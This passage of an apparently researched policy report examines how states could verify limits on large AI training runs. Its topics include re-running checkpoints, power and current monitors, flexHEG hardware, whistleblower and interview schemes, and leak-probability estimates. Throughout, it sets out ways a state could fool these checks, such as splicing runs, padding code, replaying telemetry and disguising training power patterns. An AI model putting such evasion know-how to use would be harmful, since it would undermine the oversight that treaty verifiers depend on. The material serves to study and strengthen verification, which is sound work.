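The procedure can also stop early. A fails the challenge if it cannot produce data that match a hash. If the re-run gives a different result, A may have lied about the work or its settings, or there may have been a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. If the two computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the parties investigate why. B could rig its equipment to leak information through deliberate faults, one bit at a time, so the parties need to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

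A small number of challenges can be enough. The run lasts 172,800 minutes, and if A falsified 1 per cent of them, 300 random one-minute challenges would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one falsified minute. Repeating 300 minutes of work by 25,000 chips takes about 5,200 chip-days, or 0.17 per cent of the original run. A cluster of 1,000 similar chips could do it in just over five days.

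This estimate, which is an illustration and not part of the draft, assumes that A has a checkpoint for every minute. With hourly checkpoints, B would have to repeat whole hours, which takes 60 times as much computation. But if each checkpoint takes up one terabyte, A would need 172,800 terabytes to store one for every minute and only 2,880 to store one for every hour. A could store the hourly checkpoints and recreate the others when B asks for them, if it can repeat its own work exactly.

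### Records made to pass the test

A successful re-run shows that the declared work leads to the declared result. B also has to know that A had no easier way to produce the record. Baker and colleagues describe several easier ways A might try.

A could join parts of two different training runs and present them as one. Only the minute at the join would fail the test, and re-running 300 randomly chosen minutes would give B a 0.17 per cent chance of finding it. To catch this, B needs a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every minute, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

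A could also write "training" code that copies finished weights out of a file that it has labelled as data. B can make this harder by insisting that the code follow the structure of gradient descent, the standard method of training:

W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i)), where g(i) = ∇L(f(X(i); W(i))).

W(i) is the weights after step i, and X(i) is the batch of data used next. The model f processes the batch, L measures the model's error, and the gradient g(i) shows how that error changes with each weight. The update rule u turns the gradients into a change in the weights. B's software would connect these parts and otherwise keep them isolated. B could also require u to be short, for instance under 10,000 characters of code, which would leave little room to hide a finished model in it.

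A third defence is to randomise the starting weights and the order of the data in a way that B can verify, which defeats any trick that relies on arranging the data carefully. But a random order fixed in advance does not suit training in which the model generates new data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement learning. In that case, B would have to check how A generated the data. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences, and a new attack may still get past them.

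An honest Prover can fail a re-run too, because large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. The parties can control the order, which sometimes slows the computation, or measure the normal variation and set a tolerance, though a wider tolerance makes cheating easier to hide. Baker and colleagues think that controlling the order would add little overhead for inference. For training, they report that in some experiments the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

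B may not trust chips of A's design for the re-run, but results from a different design will match the original less closely. Software could imitate A's chips on B's hardware, but one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation. For the 300 minutes in the example, that would mean 52 million chip-days, or 17 times the whole original run. It is more practical to use A's type of chip under B's control and check the results roughly against other hardware.

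### Power as a check on the total

A could pass every test of its declared run and still have trained something else on the same chips. To check whether the declared jobs account for all the chips' computation, B could use power meters and other analog sensors. B would look for jobs that took longer than necessary, power use beyond what the jobs need, and patterns over time that do not fit the jobs.

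No sensor measures the rate of computation directly. An AI chip may perform anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the arithmetic it is capable of, depending on the job and the quality of the code. Suppose A declares a job that used 30 per cent. If better code could have reached 40 per cent, A could have finished the job in three quarters of the time and used the rest for something else. B has to decide whether A's engineers wrote slow code or A is hiding work. A can make that harder by padding the declared code with useless operations, or by claiming to have run the same calculation more often than it did. B would then have to look for duplicates and analyse the code. Baker and colleagues consider padding harder to detect than duplicates.

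In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measure the remaining doubt by the largest hidden computation, relative to the machine's declared capacity, that a power record cannot rule out. They conclude that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly, but that the limit is much tighter if the Verifier can also re-run the declared work under the conditions it observed.

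The running example shows how precise power accounting has to be. Suppose B cannot rule out hidden work equal to 5 per cent of capacity. If A does a whole forbidden run at one average data centre, the run uses 32 per cent of that site's capacity for the year and stands out. If A spreads it evenly over all 40 sites, it uses 0.8 per cent of each, well within the error. Five per cent of national capacity is enough for about six forbidden runs a year. Power accounting therefore works much better against a state that has to train at one site than against one that can train across many, as Harack and colleagues assume a state can.

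Two other studies try to identify the kind of work instead of measuring the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a passive power meter to look for training hidden in a declared inference workload, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current supplied to the chip. A power meter should be easier for A to accept than a tap because it does not copy data. But B would still need re-runs too, since a plausible power record does not show which model A trained.

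### A building that both sides secure

Most of these methods need a place to bring together A's secret records and B's secret tests. Harack and colleagues would use their neutral data centre for this and put simple monitoring devices in the data centres that do the actual AI work. Baker and colleagues describe a similar "trusted cluster" and explain how the two sides could share the job of securing it.

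In this arrangement, B supplies and operates the computers so that it can trust the results, while A controls the room around them so that it can be sure of what leaves. A's guards check that no unapproved cables run out of the room, and may line the room with metal to block radio signals. They also search people leaving and watch what appears on the screens. A can be fairly safe while knowing very little about the inside of B's computers, as long as the only output is a small number of bits that A can count.

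A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so B could not copy it through 300 one-bit verdicts. But one well-chosen bit can still reveal something valuable, such as whether A's model uses a certain technique. A will therefore want to know what kind of questions B is asking, even if the exact questions stay secret. If B discloses too much about them, however, A can train a model to pass.

The working draft puts the evaluation room inside the Prover's own data centre, so that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. A would probably find this easier to accept than sending its best model to a neutral site. But A has 40 data centres, and B might have to install and protect equipment at each of them. Both sides could concentrate their guards and experts at a single neutral site, though A would have to transport its records there. The neutral site looks more practical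 for a few very large training runs, while local rooms look more practical for routine checks of millions of user requests.

### flexHEGs, and the step from checking to blocking

Everything described so far produces evidence, and governments have to decide how to act on it. Some devices could also stop forbidden work. The most developed proposal of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA.

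A flexHEG has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors how the AI chip is used and checks this against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering. The processor accepts changes to the rules only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved them. In the strongest version, the chip's data pass through the guarantee processor, which could replace the card that connects the chip to the network. B then doesn't have to trust the inner workings of the AI chip.

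In the example, the guarantee processors at a data centre could jointly count the operations in a training run. If the count reached 10^26 without proof of a safety test, they could record a violation for B to discover, or cut off the data and end the run.

These two responses need different enclosures. For verification, the enclosure only has to show marks of tampering, because a state that wants to cheat in secret will not risk breaking open thousands of devices that inspectors may examine. For blocking, it must also permanently disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the controls, because a state that openly leaves the treaty no longer needs to hide tampering. If A expels the inspectors and cuts the taps, B finds out at once, but A still has a million working chips and can complete a run at the limit in less than three days.

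Offline licensing is a simpler way of blocking. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work only while they hold a valid licence, and encrypted links that limit how many chips can join a cluster. Licensing helps with hidden data centres, where monitoring devices are useless, because the chips would stop working once their licences ran out. It does not affect older chips built without it, or chips from a secret factory. The paper also treats protection against physical attack by a well-resourced state as an open problem.

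Blocking would let B switch off A's data centres, perhaps in a dispute unrelated to AI, so A would be reckless to accept it without safeguards. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also suggest letting a known group of A's own chips issue the licences, so that B could see every licence but not refuse one. This removes the power to block but still helps with hidden chips, which seems a better arrangement for two rivals of similar strength.

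Either way, both sides need to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider adapting existing designs, developing a new one jointly, or duplicating the critical parts. With duplication, each bloc makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. In Aarne and Petrie's example, overhead rises from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost. For A's chips at $30,000 each, that would be a rise from $1.5 billion to $3 billion.

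The working draft is more sceptical and recommends giving low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. It argues that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Giving each bloc its own processor avoids part of this problem, since neither has to rely on the other's. But both would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors, and Aarne and Petrie consider physical protection a less established science than cryptography.

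### Lead times and numbers of devices

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a flexHEG to all leading chip designs. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Chips with a built-in flexHEG would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace them, counting from when manufacturers start work. A firmware update would be much faster but would rely on the limited security of existing chips.

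Off-chip devices avoid the wait for a new generation of chips. The working draft aims for deployment within weeks or months using parts already on sale, but this is a design requirement, not a forecast based on a finished system. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort, an estimate that covers both the neutral data centre and the monitoring devices. Retrofitting may therefore save several years, but verification would not be ready for a treaty signed tomorrow.

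The number of devices depends on how much error the parties can accept. Baker and colleagues think that precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean two million devices for A and B together. For comparison, Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. With one device per rack of 32 chips, the two states would need only about 62,000, but the monitoring would be less precise. The working draft's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 per chip, that is less than $3,000 for each chip, and ideally less than $300, including its share of the guards, the evaluation rooms and the re-runs.

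The acceptable error also shrinks with time. If A doubles its stock of chips, an uncertainty of 5 per cent could hide about 12 forbidden runs a year instead of six. If better algorithms also halve the computing needed for a dangerous model, it could hide about 25. Baker and colleagues therefore expect off-chip devices to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, or for longer if societies become better at withstanding misuse of AI. On-chip records could later be more precise, but states that want them would have to start redesigning their chips long before the off-chip devices became inadequate.

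## How verification through people works, and what limits it

Personnel-based verification relies on the difficulty of keeping a secret among many people while somebody is systematically looking for leaks. It needs little new technology, so states could start talking to each other's engineers much sooner than they could verify compliance through hardware. New chips would take years to design and install, and the monitoring devices that states could add to existing data centres are not ready. But the strength of personnel-based verification depends on how many people take part in a violation and how each of them behaves, and both are hard to measure.

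### Who would know about a violation

A forbidden training run involves more people than the engineers who write the code. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would have evidence of each type of violation. For State A in the running example, the list looks like this:

| Violation | People with evidence of it |
|---|---|
| A false declaration, or a missing safety test | Researchers and engineers on the declared work, officials who ordered the violation, and specialists who defeat the monitoring devices |
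| An undeclared run on known chips | Similar people on the secret run, and the staff who manage the data centre's computers |
| A hidden data centre | Similar people on the secret run, and builders, guards, maintenance crews, suppliers of chips and power, and finance, procurement and legal staff |

The list of people is longest for a hidden data centre, and State B can learn nothing about such a site from meters and taps on known chips. Many of these people would not realise they were helping to break a treaty. An electrician might know only that a warehouse has an unusually large power supply, but that fact can still contradict State A's declaration if B has a way to learn of it.

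### Protected whistleblowing

An employee who wants to report A has to reach B without A finding out. Ordinary encryption protects a message in transit, but it does not help someone who works under video surveillance or on a computer A has compromised. Baker and colleagues therefore propose face-to-face visits to a building near A's offices, guarded by B. A would have to send relevant employees there at regular intervals, each for the same length of time, so that neither the visit nor its length would identify a whistleblower.

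The interviews would not take many staff. If A sent 10,000 employees twice a year for half an hour each, the visits would take 10,000 hours a year, or the work of about six full-time interviewers. Agreeing on who should go would be much harder. Large suppliers such as TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, so B would have to choose, and A could leave out the people who know most or send impostors. B could compare A's list with publications and social media, check whether the number of people in each role is plausible, and test whether visitors know what their job requires. An impostor could also report the deception.

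A could help employees spot a false declaration by loading the relevant parts of its declarations onto a laptop in the building. An employee would read the parts about their own work while representatives of both states stayed in the room, where they could not see the screen or keyboard. An engineer who had spent the spring on a large training run would notice if the declaration listed the chips used for that run as idle. B would take only a cryptographic hash from the laptop, to confirm that A had shown its employees the same declaration it gave to B.

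The two states would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. A report could describe a suspected violation and where to look for evidence, but could not include copies of A's code or model weights. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter version in which each visitor passes on a single bit ("violation" or "no violation") and both sides see only the group's pooled result.

The stricter version protects A's secrets and the visitor's identity, but it gives B very little to act on. Even when a state is complying, unhappy or mistaken employees may report a violation. If each of 287 visitors had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting one, B would have a 94 per cent chance of receiving at least one false report. B would therefore have to treat a report as a reason to investigate, for example by re-running part of A's declared work. For similar reasons, Baker and colleagues suggest paying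 rewards only when other evidence confirms an allegation. They also suggest offering asylum, and Harack and colleagues would extend sanctuary in a non-aligned country to the whistleblower's family.

A determined state could keep its secret project away from everyone who makes these visits, or staff the project with loyal people. It could also threaten employees' relatives, or convince employees that it would learn who had talked. Employees might believe this even if B guarded its records well, since A's intelligence service could try to steal them. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programmes can help in relatively open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but do not rely on them for armed forces or secret government projects.

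### Interviews, and how well people detect lies

Interviews let B seek information without waiting for somebody to come forward. The IAEA can already interview declared nuclear staff. B could ask a data-centre manager how many chips were out of service in March, ask a purchasing clerk how many replacements arrived, and compare both answers with A's declaration. People who have agreed to lie may make mistakes about details they did not think to rehearse.

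To protect its secrets, A would insist on a short, agreed list of topics, and it could ask its employees afterwards whether B had kept to the list. But A could also use that conversation to find out what each employee said. Harack and colleagues doubt that the two sides could find an acceptable balance when the stakes are high. They expect a state would never accept interviews searching enough to be reliable, because an engineer could easily reveal something sensitive by accident. A treaty could oblige employees to tell the truth, but B would have no reason to believe that they did.

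B should not expect its interviewers to recognise liars by their behaviour. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and mistook 39 per cent of the true statements for lies.

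At those rates, if 20 out of 300 interviewees were lying, B's interviewers would correctly suspect about 9 of them and wrongly suspect about 109 honest people. If B already thought there was a 10 per cent chance that an engineer was lying, an interviewer's suspicion should raise that to only about 12 per cent. An engineer hiding a treaty violation has more to lose than a volunteer in an experiment and may be more nervous, but A could coach the engineer for weeks.

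Interviewers detect lies better when they can compare the answers with evidence. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, taught police trainees to hold back what they knew until a mock suspect had given a full account. The trained group judged 85 per cent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the untrained group. This was a single experiment with staged offences, so the 85 per cent may not carry over to engineers backed by a government. Still, it suggests that a power record or a list of chip deliveries could make B's interviews much more useful, provided that A's employees do not know exactly what B has.

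Better lie-detection technology would also help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it.

### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computers without A's permission. They could look for all the violations in the table, including a hidden data centre that no inspector has a reason to visit. States already have these agencies, so B could start before a treaty was signed. A country with a weak intelligence service could rely partly on stronger ones. In an agreement that included the United States and China, for example, a third country might trust each of them to watch the other, since both would have strong reasons to.

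No agreed safeguards protect A's secrets from spying. An agency that breaks into A's network to look for a forbidden run may also copy the model, and A's only protection is its own security. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, partly because giving an international body the power to spy would put every member's secrets at new risk.

B may also be unable to use what it learns. Suppose an informant in a construction company tells B about A's 41st data centre. If B makes the evidence public, A may work out who the informant is, but if B keeps it secret, other countries have to take B's word. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. B could get around it by asking to inspect several sites, including the suspicious one, but only if the treaty gives it that right.

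B also cannot count on always having such an informant. A's security may improve, and the two states' intelligence agencies may not be equally good, so one side could learn much more than the other. Harack and colleagues therefore expect intelligence to play a supporting role in regulating AI, as a separate source that B can use to check A's declarations.

### Controls on staff

A could also try to show that its AI researchers work only on permitted projects. It could give B evidence of how it recruits and supervises them, and bar them from second jobs. It could limit where they travel and whom they meet, restrict the devices and software they use, and make certain work illegal. Governments have used strict controls of this kind before, including in the Manhattan Project.

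These controls could reveal that a known researcher had disappeared from a declared project or had used a computer outside the permitted system. But A would have to show that its written rules matched its actual practice. It could give B thousands of pages on personnel management while using loyalty tests and threats that appear in none of them. The controls also would not reveal a second team that A never declared.

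These measures could place a heavy burden on both sides. A liberal democracy would struggle to justify such limits on its citizens' freedom, and even a list of where key researchers live and work could help a foreign intelligence service. Harack and colleagues consider using AI systems to monitor the staff, but such a system would hold so much sensitive information that hackers would find it an extremely valuable target. It would also miss anyone it didn't cover. Controls on contact and travel also make it harder for an employee to approach B, so a treaty that used them would have to exempt visits to B's building.

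### Inspectors

Unlike the other human sources, inspectors work for the Verifier, so they do not need anyone in A to be disloyal. They can count chips, check cabling and examine seals on monitoring equipment. They could also visit data centres during construction, when hidden rooms are easier to find, and compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could record whether anyone moved chips or touched the monitoring devices.

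To check sites that A has not declared, B would need the right to a challenge inspection, in which it can demand to see a particular place. A would worry that B might use this right to look inside a weapons factory, so the treaty could limit the number of challenges and let A cover equipment that has nothing to do with AI. Harack and colleagues also advise states to start keeping AI data centres away from military sites now, so that a future inspection would not expose anything else.

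A could respond by hiding the site well enough that B never asks to see it, by dividing the work among many small sites, or even by building a data centre underwater. But Baker and colleagues point out that only a few companies have experience with underwater data centres, and their employees could talk. An unusual hiding place may therefore protect A from satellites and inspectors but expose it to informants.

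### How likely is a leak?

For whistleblowers, interviewees and informants alike, B needs at least one person with knowledge of the violation to reveal it. Suppose that N people know, that each has a chance p of revealing the project within a year, and that they decide independently. The chance that one person stays silent is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

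P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three AI models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding the Microsoft staff who supported the training, 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret project within a year, a project with 287 people has a 94 per cent chance of leaking in that time, but a cell of 20 has only an 18 per cent chance.

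The three developers define "contributor" differently, and their lists probably leave out builders, suppliers and many other employees, but a secret project would not need everyone who works on a commercial product. The bigger uncertainty is the value of p, because the 1 per cent is only an illustration.

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from three real secrets. He wanted to know whether conspiracy theories such as a faked moon landing were plausible, given how many people would have had to stay silent. The secrets were the internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming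 out by the time it did, and worked backwards to a yearly leak rate per person. The rate was about 0.0004 per cent for the NSA and Tuskegee cases and 0.0245 per cent for the FBI.

With these rates, the simple formula gives a very different picture of the same projects:

| Chance that one person leaks in a year | 20 people | 287 people | 529 people | 1,254 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (illustration) | 18% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
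| 0.1 per cent (illustration) | 2% | 25% | 41% | 71% |
| 0.0245 per cent (Grimes's highest) | 0.5% | 7% | 12% | 26% |
| 0.0004 per cent (Grimes's lowest) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

For an even chance of a leak within a year, about 70 people would need to know the secret at a leak rate of 1 per cent, 2,800 at Grimes's highest rate and 170,000 at his lowest. If his estimates apply to AI projects, B can expect almost no help from leaks.

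### How far to trust the leak rates

Grimes's rates are deliberately low, because he wanted to give conspiracy theories the benefit of the doubt. For the NSA case, he assumed all 30,000 employees knew about the surveillance, although he thought the real number was probably much smaller. If only 300 had known, the same method would give a rate of 0.04 per cent, a hundred times higher. For the FBI, he used 500 forensic staff because the scandal went beyond hair analysis. With only the 28 hair analysts, the rate would be 0.44 per cent, and a project with 287 people would have a 72 per cent chance of leaking within a year.

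Another bias works in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody can count the secrets that were kept. Grimes acknowledges that this could make his rates too high, but thinks his cautious assumptions more than make up for it. There is no good way to check, because the missing cases are still secret. Hagen also notes that intelligence agencies divide up information so that one leak reveals little, and that some of their staff are professional secret-keepers. Both points apply more to a state's AI project than to a public health service.

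The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of the curves for the chance of exposure went down over time, even though a secret can't become unexposed. In the same discussion, another reader argued that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when one result was more than 50 times larger than the others.

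Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, accepted the mathematical point and replaced the formula for groups that change in size. The new formula adds up the risk over the whole life of the secret, so shrinking the team after the run does not undo the risk A has already taken. The results for groups of constant size, including the three leak rates, did not change. The second objection is therefore still the more serious for a Verifier.

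The leak also has to come in time. Hagen points out that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they achieve their aim. In the running example, a run at the treaty limit takes 116 days at an average data centre. With 287 people and a yearly leak rate of 1 per cent, the chance of a leak in that time is 60 per cent, compared with 94 per cent over a full year. If A used its whole national stock, the run would take less than three days and the chance would be about 2 per cent. Planning would take longer than the run, which gives B more time, but only if one of the planners is willing to talk. A later leak could still lead to penalties, though A would already have the model.

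### Why people do not decide independently

The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak, and that everyone is equally likely to do so. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the corrected version, also assumes that leaks are independent. But people on a secret project have the same managers, hear the same justification for the work and face the same threats, so if A can frighten one of them into silence, it can probably frighten most of the others.

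A simple calculation, not taken from the published studies, illustrates how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that A has complete control over its staff and nobody will ever talk, and that otherwise each person has a 2 per cent chance of talking. The average chance per person is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a leak from 287 people drops from 94 per cent to 50 per cent. With 1,254 people, it is still 50 per cent. For the cell of 20, it falls only from 18 per cent to 17 per cent.

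Shared loyalty or fear therefore removes much of the advantage B gets from a large project. B would gain more from one person outside A's usual system of control, such as a foreign supplier's engineer, than from another hundred people inside it.

Influence between colleagues can also help B. An engineer who learns that others have doubts may be more willing to speak, and a first report may encourage a second. Grimes's model leaves out such interactions, and he suggests that simulations of individual people could capture them. B would want to protect the first whistleblower well and visibly, because everyone else would be watching how that person was treated.

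### What gets easier as the project grows

Even with these doubts about p, the scalability argument against people looks weaker for whistleblowers and informants than for inspectors, because every extra chip adds to an inspector's work but not to an informant's. If a larger forbidden project needs more engineers, builders and suppliers, more people might reveal it, and B would not necessarily have to hire anyone.

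Verification through people also helps detect training divided among many sites, which power meters can miss. A run that A spreads over all 40 data centres uses less than 1 per cent of each site's yearly capacity, too little to identify from meter readings. If A needs five people at each site to disguise the work, it needs 200 accomplices. If each has a 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. At a single site, A would need only five accomplices and the chance would be 5 per cent, but the run would probably show up in the power record. B would lose the advantage of having so many potential informants if A could disguise the work from one central control room.

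Human sources can also help protect the monitoring hardware. To defeat it, A would need people to find a flaw, tamper with devices or alter a chip's design. One person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Few people have the necessary expertise. An academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. Another academic estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious researchers.

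B might be able to give most of the leading experts a safe way to report violations, but it would be less likely to know about specialists whom A's intelligence service had trained in secret. Even so, A would have to both defeat the device and trust everyone who helped not to report it, which is harder than doing either alone.

### Small teams and automated research

A state that understands the leak formula will try to reduce both N and p. It can choose a few people with a record of loyalty, tell each of them only what they need to know, and keep them under surveillance. If the team has 20 people and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of a leak that year is only about 2 per cent. These precautions might slow the project or exclude some of the best researchers. But a government that expected a decisive advantage from the model might well accept that, and that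 is when B most needs verification to work.

AI models are getting better at software engineering and AI research, which may make small teams more practical. Baker and colleagues warn that personnel-based verification could become less effective if developers need fewer people.

A developer might instead use automation to do more research with the same staff. If A did use it to replace people, the effect on leaks would be small at first. If each of the 287 people has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, cutting their number by a quarter would lower the chance of a leak from 94 per cent to 88 per cent, and cutting it by 90 per cent would lower the chance to 25 per cent. B's human sources could therefore keep most of their value for some time and then lose it quickly.

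Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved even if AI can do all the engineering. Somebody has to lead the project and oversee the systems, and people may still build and maintain the data centres. These workers know less about the model than an engineer does, so B would learn more from them about hidden buildings than about false declarations.

Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A could skip or remove that training, but the people who decided to do so could report it. B would also need to check that A's projects used the AI systems trained to report, which brings back the problem of verifying what runs on the chips.

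## What technical tests have shown about the hardware

Researchers have begun to measure how well instruments can identify what AI chips are running, and most of their results date from 2026. The instruments work well when the chips' owner is honest, but results are more mixed when the researchers try to cheat. Most of the experiments are also very small compared with a data centre of 25,000 chips.

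### Telling training from other work

Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate disguise. Several studies have since tried to do so. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the counters Nvidia chips already keep of their power use, temperature, memory and activity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current in the supply cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, with a clamp-on probe. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used the same type of probe but fitted its software only to permitted work, so that anything else should raise an alarm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

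| Study | Scale | Result without disguise | Weakest result against disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 chip models, up to 8 chips at once, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 chip, 930 honest and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | 1 chip, 23.4 hours | 1 false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of 5-second windows detected |
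| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulation only | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 27% of 5-minute windows detected, 87% of runs over a day |

Rahman and Tajdari ran the broadest of these tests. They devised 20 families of disguise and tested the software on each family after training it only on the others, to imitate a Prover who invents a new trick. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar disguises was 92 per cent, but it fell below 90 per cent for five families. The software still recognised at least 99.6 per cent of runs that spread the work over several chips.

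These figures are valid only if the owner cannot falsify the counters. State A's own software would read the counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that A could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the protection against this does not yet exist.

A probe that B owns avoids the problem, but B would need access to A's machines and probably a continuous presence on site. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, training stood out mainly because the chip briefly draws less power each time it updates the model's weights. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed brief updates to a small, added set of weights into ordinary inference. A rule based on the dip in power brought detection back to at least 98 per cent, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it for this disguise, and another disguise might need another rule. This disguise suits adapting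 an existing model better than training a new one, so it matters less for a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

The four disguises in that study slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. At those rates, a forbidden run at one of A's average data centres would take between 161 and 378 days instead of 116, which would give inspectors and informants longer to find it.

A classifier that works in one laboratory may not work in another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software to new recordings from an H200. One version detected the hidden training but also classified every recording of a model processing users' prompts as training. The other rarely made that mistake, but it missed the best-hidden training run completely. The two studies sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain part of the failure. B would have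 to deal with such differences at 40 data centres.

There is less evidence on network traffic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that B could use traffic inside a server to distinguish training from inference, because both run faster when neighbouring chips share the work. They also doubt that B could rely on the number of chips in a job, since a state can split a large job into small ones. These are expert judgements, and experiments could still overturn them.

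### Recording what is permitted

Instead of trying to recognise training, B could record what every permitted job looks like and investigate anything that differs. B would then not have to guess in advance how A might disguise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

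The weakness is the reference recording, which B has to make on A's chips. When the same study added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero, and the monitor gave no warning of a fault. Testing it with undisguised training did not reveal the fault either, because the monitor still recognised more than 99 per cent of that training. B would therefore need to witness the recording, make sure that A was not training anything at the time, and test the monitor with cases that resemble a well-disguised run.

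If the reference leaves out permitted activity by mistake, the monitor raises false alarms instead. When the researcher left out idle time, the monitor signalled an alarm during almost all idle periods. With a reference recorded in a single session, it also flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days. The experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters, while A may serve many large models and change them often. Each new type of job would require another recording session, and the study did not test how the effort grows as job types are added.

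### False alarms across a million chips

A low error rate in the laboratory can still produce many false alarms in a national system. Suppose that one of A's data centres declares only inference but secretly trains on 250 of its 25,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari's software recognised 98.9 per cent of training and mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training. At those rates, B would correctly flag about 247 chips and wrongly flag about 757, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Repeating the test would help only if the errors were random, but software that mistakes a permitted job for training once will probably do so again.

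The monitor fitted to permitted work seems better, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if every chip in A's stock had its own monitor with that rate, B would receive about 2.7 million false alarms a day. One alarm is also too few to estimate the rate reliably, and nearly all of the 8.8 hours were idle time. The monitor ran during less than half an hour of inference and raised no alarms then, so the true rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour.

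B could reduce the number by ignoring isolated alarms. A forbidden run on 25,000 chips should set off thousands of monitors at once, which independent faults would not do. The experiment used only one chip, so it cannot confirm this. A new software version could also set off thousands at once, and B would then have to ask A for an explanation and check it.

### Meters for a whole building

One meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than 25,000 probes. Large training runs alternate between calculation, which takes a lot of power, and communication between chips, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. In the simulation for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a meter taking two readings a second was fast enough to follow the cycle.

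The study tried eight ways to hide the cycle, and only one defeated the detector in five-minute observations. That method varied the amount of work in each step so much that the detector missed up to 73 per cent of them. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small training experiments, the method required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If that also held for large models, the forbidden run at A's average data centre would take 224 to 426 days.

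The main reason for caution is that all the power data came from a simulated data centre. Other work with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector. In the simulation, the main training run used 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power. A could instead spread its 25,000 chips' worth of training evenly over all 40 sites, using 2.5 per cent of the chips at each. The published detection rates do not cover that case.

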